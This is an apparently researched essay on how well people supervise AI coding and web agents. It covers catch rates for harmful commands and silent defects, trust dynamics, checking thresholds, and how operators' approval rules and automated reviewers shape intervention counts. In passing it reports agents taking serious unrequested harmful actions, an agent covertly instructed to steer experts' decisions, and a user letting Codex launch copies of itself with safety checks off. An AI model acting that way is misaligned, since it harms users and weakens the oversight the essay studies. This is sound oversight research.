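The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the command, and developers say they check more when more is at stake. One interviewed developer reads and approves every line of code that will become part of a larger system. Another, who builds prototypes for demonstrations, is happy to let the agent "run wild". A careful developer doing important work would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%, although it is hard to say how much more. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive than usual.

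People sometimes let damaging actions through when supervising agents on real projects. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. Flagged sessions are unusual, however, and the figure counts only harmful actions that users let through. To calculate a catch rate, Anthropic would also need to count the harmful actions that users refused.

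Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the test in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, a change that is easier to justify if people are bad at reviewing commands. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Cat Wu of Anthropic had told him a few weeks earlier to expect the results. She said that with auto mode the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". An independent repeat would be valuable because Anthropic commissioned the test and decided which results to report, though this doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143.

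The test also compares the automated reviewer with typical users. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledged that the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In August, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The test is good evidence that most people don't read routine prompts closely when little is at stake, but it doesn't establish how much they could catch if they tried.

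### Defects that pass the checks

People who review finished work can take their time, run the code and compare it with the requirements. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well reviewers do under these conditions. Each participant completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and contained a silent defect in another. In the third, an obvious fault made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could hardly overlook this failure because they couldn't submit their work until the checks passed. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

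The silent defects were ordinary programming mistakes. Participants most often fixed the one in a billing task, where the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the total. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero. Participants least often fixed the one in a timetable task, where the agent was supposed to merge overlapping classes but also merged classes when one began just as the other ended.

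In the first round, participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they resolved 18 of 35. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks seemed better targeted, and they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant, who had been sure that all three solutions were right, began to suspect a trap after learning that one had failed. Developers seldom find out so quickly which errors they have missed, and even with this feedback participants failed to resolve almost half of the defects.

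These catch rates are higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Participants had a list of requirements and were responsible for a short piece of code, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in the middle of other work.

Participants were usually confident even when they had missed the defect, and seeing their results barely lowered their confidence. On these tasks it averaged 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. These ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than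 others.

Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure prompted closer checking and that a single success was enough to end it, but they consider this tentative because the 11 tasks came from only six people.

Participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their extra alertness after a failure had only worn off following a correct task, they should have caught about 39% again, but they caught 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start. With six people, though, much of the drop could be chance.

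### Why activity is a poor measure of oversight

Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Typing speed, number of deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish the two groups. People also spent longer on tasks where they recognised the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they did not. Those who recognised the defect were most likely reading the code, going back to the requirements and working out what might go wrong, none of which requires typing. An operator who counted keystrokes or clicks as a sign of careful oversight would miss most of this work.

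Finding a defect may itself account for some of the extra time, because the person then has to work out how to fix it. A pause also doesn't prove that anyone is reading. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A log would show the same silence for that person as for a careful reader. The experiment also recorded eye movements and heart measurements, but neither reliably identified the people who caught defects.

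People can also be busy without judging the work. Another interviewee said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if most of the replies were "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever hadn't worked. In 23 of the experiment's 71 silent-defect tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

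Intervention counts have the same weakness. They go up when someone who has no idea what is wrong tells the agent to try again, but not when someone studies a sound piece of code for ten minutes and accepts it.

### Watching an agent use manipulative web pages

An agent can also go wrong because a web page steers it. Designers sometimes use "dark patterns", which push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising an agent that uses websites on their behalf. They built 16 mock websites, each with a different dark pattern, and recruited 22 people. Each participant did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator and could let it continue or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions.

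In the table of results, there are 10 websites out of 16 where participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing Operator than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. But according to the paper's text, they did better on 14.

Much of the credit belongs to the agent, Operator, which avoided 11 of the manipulations without supervision in an earlier phase of the study. On the other five websites, it stopped to ask the user what to do, so the outcomes there depended most on human judgement.

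| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, so the differences between rows are uncertain. But most participants fell for the last two, even with an agent that tended to ask at the right moment.

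The study's design may also have made the supervisors look more effective than they were. Participants often ended a task because Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, even when they had not spotted the manipulation. Every website in the study was manipulative, so every such stop counted as a success. On honest websites, the same caution would have produced false alarms, which the study could not measure.

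Participants also noticed less of the page when they were watching the agent. They said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." If an agent never displays the better option, its supervisor has no reason to object to the agent's choice.

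Participants were more careful when Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before it placed an order, and almost always examined what it had done. Anthropic's testers behaved very differently, perhaps because Operator asked at moments that plainly mattered, while Claude Code may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. Tang and colleagues didn't vary the number of requests, so we can't tell from their study whether asking less often makes people read more closely.

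### The shortcuts developers take

The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* help explain why supervisors miss bad actions. The 17 developers interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. They relied mostly on reviewing the result, and they had found ways to shorten that review because a full one takes so long.

One shortcut is to assume that the agent did what its plan said. A developer who took this shortcut said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between." This makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because a developer who has carefully corrected a plan may then assume the agent followed it and miss where it didn't.

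Many developers also take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, because test results are much quicker to read than code. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee the tests. But tests are hard to guarantee. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the automatic checks, and one participant who missed a defect likewise said the solution seemed correct because both the test cases and the final check had passed.

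Developers also skim the agent's summary of its changes or the names of the functions it wrote, and investigate only if something seems odd. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to reveal the mistake in the timetable task, a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been "less than".

Finally, developers tend to trust the agent in areas they don't know well, where they are least able to check its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit".

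Expertise doesn't prevent this kind of deference. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 analysts with experience in working out causes from data used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers secretly told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts chose the option the agent argued for 86% of the time. Without its influence, the figure would have been about 50%. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

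Because both options were reasonable, going along with the agent was not a missed error. The agent also had instructions not to misrepresent the data and to change its position if the evidence went against it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often analysts would accept a bad choice. But people who so readily give up their own view of a familiar problem may find it hard to resist a well-argued mistake. They may also not realise they have given way. Afterwards, 52% of questionnaire respondents felt the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

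The researchers who interviewed the developers don't regard the shortcuts as laziness. Someone else's code is slow to read, and each fix the agent makes may change other things, so the developer has to review everything again. A shortcut that catches most serious errors may be a sensible compromise. The interviews can't show whether these shortcuts do, because they record how developers describe their work, not how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same large company as the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, and live monitoring might matter more in longer ones.

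Still, the shortcuts fit the experiments well. People catch errors that show up in the few places they look, such as a failed test or a plan that heads in the wrong direction. In the study of manipulative websites, 70% of participants shopping for themselves noticed when an extra item appeared in the basket. People are much more likely to miss a dangerous command among routine ones, or code that breaks a requirement no test covers.

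An agent's intervention count can fall much faster than the number of bad actions its supervisor misses. Visible failures are the easiest for both supervisors and developers to find, so developers may remove those first. Suppose that 60 of an agent's 100 bad actions are visible failures, of which the supervisor catches 90%, and the other 40 are silent, of which she catches 40%. She catches 70 in total and misses 30. The developers then eliminate 50 of the visible failures and none of the silent ones. Working with the same care as before, she now catches 25 and misses 25. Her catches have fallen by almost two-thirds, but the number she misses has fallen by only a sixth.

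## How does growing trust change when people step in?

An agent's intervention count can fall because its supervisors have come to trust it, even if it keeps making the same mistakes. John Lee and Katrina See's influential *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and those who trust it too little do work by hand that it would have done well.

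Lee and See also ask how specific a person's trust is. A developer may have good reason to trust an agent to write tests, but not to change a production database. If a month of good tests leads her to approve database changes without reading them, her trust has spread to work she has no evidence the agent can do well.

Growing trust can improve supervision if a nervous new supervisor learns to let sound actions through and keeps catching bad ones. But she may also stop checking the agent's actions, and she intervenes less often in both cases.

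### Interventions as evidence about the person

Researchers have usually measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, call this a "snapshot" view, since trust can grow or fade during the experiment. Roboticists have built models that estimate trust moment to moment, based partly on when people step in.

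*OPTIMo*, published by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek in 2015, models how much a person trusts a robot that they supervise and can take over from. At each moment, the model assigns a probability to each possible level of trust. It updates these probabilities using the robot's recent performance and the person's behaviour. Taking over suggests low trust, and leaving the robot alone suggests high trust. Xu and Dudek trained a separate copy of the model for each person, since some people take over more readily than others. On data from a large group of roboticists, *OPTIMo* estimated trust more accurately than several earlier models and responded faster to changes.

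Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot plan around the person's trust. They called their model a trust-POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when an important fact is hidden. Here the hidden fact is how much the person trusts the robot.

In their task, a robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, one at a time. When its arm starts towards an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object instead. The team scores points for each outcome:

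| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person thinks the robot will succeed with probability p. Letting it take the wine glass is then worth 3p − 9(1 − p), or 12p − 9, points on average, which is better than stepping in only if p is above 75%. For the fish can, p has to be above 67%, and for a bottle the person never has a reason to step in.

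Real people don't follow such a rule exactly, so the model makes the better option more likely, not certain. If V is the average number of points from letting the robot continue, the simplest version of this rule is

chance of stepping in = 1 / (1 + exp(V)).

With the same robot, someone who thinks it has a 60% chance of handling the wine glass successfully steps in 86% of the time, while someone who thinks it has a 90% chance steps in 14% of the time.

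After each object, the model updates the person's trust, θ, on a scale from 1 to 7:

new θ = α·θ + β, plus some random variation.

The values of α and β depend on what has just happened, such as the robot moving a bottle successfully or the person stepping in to take the glass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.9 and β is 0.7 after a success with a bottle. Trust of 4 then becomes 4.3, and two more bottles bring it to about 4.8. Chen and colleagues estimated the real values from 76 people who rated their trust after every object. Trust rose gradually as people watched the robot succeed. When they stepped in, it stayed the same or fell slightly, perhaps because they never saw whether the robot would have succeeded. Because stepping in doesn't raise trust, a distrustful supervisor can keep making false alarms for a long time.

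The robot also has to infer from the person's actions how much they trust it. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be working with either of the two people above, whose values of p are 60% and 90%. If the person lets it take the glass, the probability that they are the more trusting one rises from 50% to 86%. If they let it take a bottle, the probability rises only to 52%, because almost anyone might allow that. Likewise, a developer who lets an agent run a hundred harmless commands has revealed little about whether she would stop it from deleting something.

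Chen and colleagues then compared two robots, using an online simulation with 201 people and a real robot arm with 20 people. One robot took the wine glass first because it was worth the most points. The other took people's trust into account when planning, and typically started with the bottles. People stepped in significantly less often with the second robot. Neither robot ever failed, so every intervention was a false alarm, and the difference in the count came entirely from the order in which the robots took the objects. The task was deliberately simple and involved only five objects, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. But an operator might similarly lower an agent's intervention count by starting its users on easy jobs.

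A team sometimes does better when the person steps in more often. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues extended the model to robots that can fail. If the robot is likely to drop the glass and the person trusts it too much, the best plan may be for the robot to fail with a bottle on purpose. This loses at most one point and prompts the person to step in before the robot reaches the glass.

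### When is it sensible to check less?

Checking takes time, so a supervisor shouldn't check everything for ever. Let L be the loss from an error that nobody catches and c the cost of one check. A check finds an error with probability e·h, the error rate times the catch rate, so it pays for itself when

e·h·L > c.

With a catch rate of 80%, a loss of $500 and a cost of $2 per check, the threshold is an error rate of 0.5%. If 25 actions in 1,000 are bad, checking them all costs $2,000 and saves $10,000. If only 4 are bad, checking them all still costs $2,000 but saves about $1,600, so the supervisor would do better to spend her time on something else.

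The threshold depends heavily on the stakes:

| Loss from an uncaught error | Checking pays if the error rate is above |
|---|---|
| $50 | 5% |
| $500 | 0.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.005%, or 1 action in 20,000 |

An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 actions is therefore reliable enough to edit a draft unchecked, but not to change a customer database. A supervisor who relaxes equally about both tasks is checking the database changes too little. The formula leaves out false alarms, which raise the threshold somewhat.

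Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related argument in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They pointed out that missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent, because a person with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, and even the best possible schedule of looking will miss some failures. In their view, researchers should first work out how often an ideal supervisor would look, and call someone complacent only if she looks less often than that. By this standard, a supervisor who stops checking $500 actions when 4 in 1,000 are bad is not complacent, even though all 4 get through.

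This standard is hard to apply because a supervisor learns the error rate mainly by checking. If she stops checking, she won't notice if the agent makes more errors after an update or on a new kind of work. Some spot checks are therefore worth doing even when each one, on its own, is likely to take more time than it saves.

A poor checker may also come to trust the agent more, and stop checking, because she missed its errors. Suppose that 30 actions in 1,000 are bad, but she only glances at them and catches 3. Her checks cost $2,000 and save $1,500, so she correctly concludes that they aren't worth the time. Careful checks with a catch rate of 80% would catch 24 errors and save $12,000, which would be worthwhile even at $5 a check. But from her own experience she knows only how often her checks find something (e·h), so she can't tell whether they find so little because the agent is good or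 because she isn't looking properly.

### What changes as people get used to a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

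Someone who looked only at approvals would conclude that supervision loosens as trust grows, while someone who looked only at interruptions would conclude the opposite. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how users supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that these users are still actively monitoring the agent.

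That is plausible, but turns vary in length, just as sessions do. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the agent took about 5 actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. If the turns of new and experienced users differed by as much, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75, even though the rate per turn had almost doubled. The comparison is rough because "expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task, not necessarily a long-time user of Claude Code. But it shows that interruptions can become more frequent per turn while becoming less frequent per action.

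Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. A user who knows exactly what she wants may interrupt more because she can tell sooner when the agent has produced it.

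### Steady rates and less scrutiny

Public logs differ from Anthropic's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their work with coding agents. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, slightly less often than Anthropic's new users, although people who install a tool to log their agents are probably not beginners. Much more often, in 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

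Both rates stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026, although developers left far more of the coding to agents over much of that period. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when the agent writes more than 99% of the code that the developer keeps. The share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50%.

If supervision had not changed, steady rates would suggest that the agents hadn't improved. But the developers may have been giving better agents harder work, or looking less closely at worse mistakes. The population also changed. The number of software projects in the data more than tripled between April and September, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

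The share of an agent's code that people keep is similarly ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65% of the lines the agent wrote in vibe coding sessions and 56% in sessions where they and the agent both wrote code. The researchers note that the agent's output may have been better suited to the task in the vibe coding sessions, or the developers may have scrutinised it less.

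Their security data suggests less scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. Yet developers pushed back equally often in both, and their objections didn't keep these vulnerabilities out. The threefold gap is not a precise measure of carelessness, because the types of project may also have differed and a third of all the scanner's findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts.

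The pushback rate is uncertain too. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label the messages, and on a test set it agreed 79% of the time with human judgement about whether a message was pushback. They also count a change of mind as a correction, so some pushback reflects the developer's plans more than the agent's mistakes. The data also leave out the most complete rejections, because the logging tool never publishes a session if the developer gives up on it and throws away everything the agent wrote.

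Developers are especially likely to interrupt an agent when it has finished a plan and is preparing to carry it out. This step is the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns but makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. Developers seem to save much of their attention for the plan, which fits the high rate at which Claude Code users reject plans. The number of interruptions would therefore change if an agent presented plans more or less often.

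### Trust, habit or fatigue

Records of behaviour show that people approve more, but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners why, interviewing 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely after it has worked reliably several times. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people may not notice their own habits or want to admit them. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring".

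The trust models predict that supervisors will relax after several reliable runs. This may be reasonable, but a few successes are weak evidence of a low error rate. An agent that fails in 5% of tasks has a 60% chance of completing ten in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5%, a supervisor would need to see about 600 tasks without a failure and be sure that they would have recognised any failure.

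People also approve an agent's actions for reasons unrelated to its reliability. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it. Among those surveyed, 42.1% sometimes skim or skip the agent's account of its reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much information. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what the user really wants. Lee and See also stressed that trust guides, but doesn't fully determine, how far people rely on a machine.

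People relax more about some actions than others, as they should under the checking threshold. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 70.1% said they supervise more closely when the work is important or risky. But these answers are self-reported, and most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

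Trust can also fall without any change in the agent. One practitioner became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about what agents had done to other people. If a widely reported accident makes thousands of users refuse more requests, an operator will see interventions rise even though the agent works as it did before.

### Earlier evidence from drivers

Studies of partly automated cars found similar changes years before coding agents existed. Vinayak Dixit, Sai Chand and Divya Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California had filed with the state. Safety drivers took control after an average of 0.83 seconds following a disengagement. They reacted more slowly when the cars had covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues interpreted as growing trust.

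Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers were more likely to take control after the system had disengaged on its own. If that pattern holds, a software fix that prevents these disengagements may also make drivers less likely to take over, and the total count would then fall by more than the number the fix prevents directly. However, they inferred trust from drivers' behaviour rather than measuring it. Cars that had covered more miles may also have been driving on different roads or handing back control in less urgent situations.

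The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, looked at drivers' attention more directly. In a field trial published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues observed 20 volunteers who each drove a car with driver assistance for four weeks. Half had a car that controlled only its speed and distance from the vehicle in front. The other half had a Volvo that could also steer to stay in its lane, although the driver still had to pay attention throughout.

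After a month with the Volvo's system, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, the IIHS's term here for a driver's inattention. The signs were taking both hands off the wheel or doing something unrelated to driving, such as using a phone. Once used to the system, drivers were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

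Only ten people drove each car, so the exact ratios are uncertain, and both cars are now old. The trial also didn't measure how many hazards the drivers missed. But their behaviour changed within weeks while they used the same system, so better technology cannot explain the change.

### Harder tasks can hide a better agent

Supervisors who trust an agent also give it harder work. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while people used the agent more for running software, analysing data and writing documents. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace. These estimates are coarse, and a more valuable task isn't always harder. But the value also rose within individual kinds of work, including building new software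 and fixing bugs.

An agent can improve at every kind of task and still make more errors overall if its users move to harder ones. In this example, its error rate falls from 2% to 1% on easy actions and from 10% to 6% on hard ones:

| Per 1,000 actions | Easy actions | Bad ones | Hard actions | Bad ones | All bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 16 | 200 | 20 | 36 |
| After | 400 | 4 | 600 | 36 | 40 |

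A supervisor who catches 80% of bad actions throughout would catch 29 before and 32 after. Anyone who used the count to judge the agent would conclude that it had become slightly worse.

Harder tasks are often harder to supervise. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that one reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If the supervisor's catch rate drops to 60% as the work gets harder, she catches 24 of the 40 bad actions. Her catches have fallen from 29 to 24, which looks like a modest improvement, but the errors she misses have risen from 7 to 16. The agent is better, but the number of catches has fallen only because she is catching a smaller share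 of the bad actions.

An agent can also take over some of the supervisor's work by asking questions before it makes a mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A good question can prevent an error that the user would otherwise have to correct, as can agreeing on a plan in advance. It is unclear how much this matters, because Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported.

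### The people who stay

Comparisons between new and experienced users have another weakness, which is that some new users quit before they become experienced. Suppose 20 of 100 new users turn on auto-approve from the start, the other 80 approve every action by hand and find it tedious, and nobody ever changes their settings. After some months, 18 of the 20 are still using the agent, but only 24 of the 80 are. Of the 42 remaining users, 18 use auto-approve, or 43%. This looks like the rise from 20% to over 40% in Anthropic's data, even though no one in the example has come to trust the agent more.

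The example is extreme, and Salerno and colleagues' interviews make it very likely that some people do relax with experience. But others may well stop using the agent. One interviewee complained that approving requests "defeats the point of being faster", and a person who feels that way can switch to auto-approve or quit.

People who get poor results may also leave sooner. In Anthropic's data on sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If people who often give up on a session eventually stop using the product, those who remain will be people who get good work out of it. They might intervene less per session than the beginners did, even if neither they nor the agent had changed.

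The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. New users approve more actions by hand, so rapid growth can lower the average use of auto-approve across an operator's users even while every individual user relies on it more.

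## How do operators' rules change the count?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Software now answered most of the permission prompts that users had answered themselves. The number of refusals by users would probably have dropped steeply between July and September, even if the agent was making just as many mistakes.

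An operator can change the intervention count overnight, whereas a supervisor's trust takes weeks or months to grow. The operator decides when supervisors must step in, which actions need approval, who gives that approval and how many people watch.

### When supervisors must step in

Companies train safety drivers to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, according to *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, so drivers often take over when nothing would have gone wrong. Uber gave its test drivers a narrower instruction for emergencies. It expected them to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the software had made an error or misidentified an object, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's drivers also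 took over in situations that weren't hazardous, and they had a button for recording that they had done so.

In signal detection theory, instructions like these set the supervisor's criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she stops an action. The table shows what happens when the careful supervisor's operator changes only this criterion. The agent still gets 100 of 1,000 actions wrong, and the supervisor is just as good at telling bad actions from sound ones.

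| Evidence she needs before stepping in | Interventions | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as before | 164 | 13 |
| Same as before | 125 | 20 |
| Twice as much | 96 | 29 |
| Eight times as much | 56 | 50 |

The strictest rule cuts her interventions by more than half, and two and a half times as many errors get through.

Press reports about leaked Uber documents suggest how much such a rule could matter on the road. In the week ending 8 March 2017, drivers took over once every 0.8 miles, according to *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017). But they took over to avoid a "critical" situation only about once every 200 miles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber's self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents* (2017). IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* explains that "critical"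 meant the situation could have caused harm or damage, and puts the fleet's distance at over 20,000 miles a week. At that distance, drivers took over about 25,000 times a week, and only about 100 of those takeovers were critical.

If Uber had told its drivers to take over only in critical situations, and they had obeyed, the count would have fallen by more than 99% with no change to the software. But drivers often can't tell in advance which situations will become critical, so they would have reacted too late to some of them.

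The count also depends on where the operator sends its cars. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, said that on sufficiently complex streets even an attentive, well-trained driver can hardly avoid touching the wheel (GM Authority, 2020). Cruise tested on such streets, so it had an interest in making this point. Anand reports in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* that Uber's cars covered 449 miles on a loop at Arizona State University without a critical intervention in one week of March 2017. A car that averaged one critical intervention every 200 miles would still cover that distance without any about 11% of the time, so the loop may not have been easier.

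An operator could also require drivers to take over in particular places, such as outside schools. On a route that passes ten schools, this would add ten takeovers however well the car drove. It would also hide any mistakes the car would have made there.

The law can leave operators to decide much of when a test driver should take over. California's older *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, in the California Code of Regulations, required a test driver who wasn't driving to be "actively monitoring" the vehicle and able to take control immediately. The California Department of Motor Vehicles has newly adopted a definition that lists more of the driver's duties, including supervising the automated system's performance. Neither version specifies how much doubt should prompt a takeover.

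### What the agent must ask about

By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without asking. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website.

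*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much this boundary matters. Of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, the agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and needed approval for only 720. Had OpenAI required approval for every action, its staff would have faced almost 14 times as many prompts from the same agent doing the same work.

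Operators can set detailed rules for what an agent may do. OpenAI lets its own staff's agents view proposed code changes without approval, blocks a public text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar web domains (OpenAI, 2026). Administrators can enforce settings that users cannot override and test different settings on different teams. Two teams in the same company might therefore report different intervention counts for the same agent.

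Some changes that reduce prompts are sensible. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who receive too many prompts for mundane actions to exempt specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. It warns against exempting every command that begins with "python", because a Python command can run almost any program, including one that deletes files.

By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written shell allow-rules, which were often very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools that amount to much the same thing. Nearly all users with rules had one this broad if those are percentages of all active users, or about half did if they are percentages of users who had written rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

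At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user told Codex that it could always start another copy of itself with the safety checks off.

These rules can move the number of refusals and the refusal rate in opposite directions. For example, a user might refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts, or 3%, and then exempt from prompting a group of commands that produced 600 of the prompts but only 6 of the refusals. She would now refuse 24 of 400 prompts, so her refusals would fall by a fifth while her refusal rate doubled to 6%. Neither she nor the agent would have changed, but six actions that she would have stopped would now go ahead.

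Users can also turn off permission checks completely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with checks off, and 62% of users had used this setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A session without prompts has no refusals, so it lowers the average number of refusals per session. If the other three-quarters of sessions averaged four refusals, the average across all sessions would be three.

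A demanding rule can weaken oversight if people find ways around it. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted automated approval because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks altogether.

### Who answers

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a second AI agent answer Codex's requests for approval. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because Codex still has to ask about the same things. The reviewer sees the request, a shortened record of the conversation and Codex's recent actions, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. It then approves or refuses the request. After a refusal, Codex must find a safer way to continue or ask the user. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50, Codex stops working on that turn. The user can authorise one retry of a refused action, but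 the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

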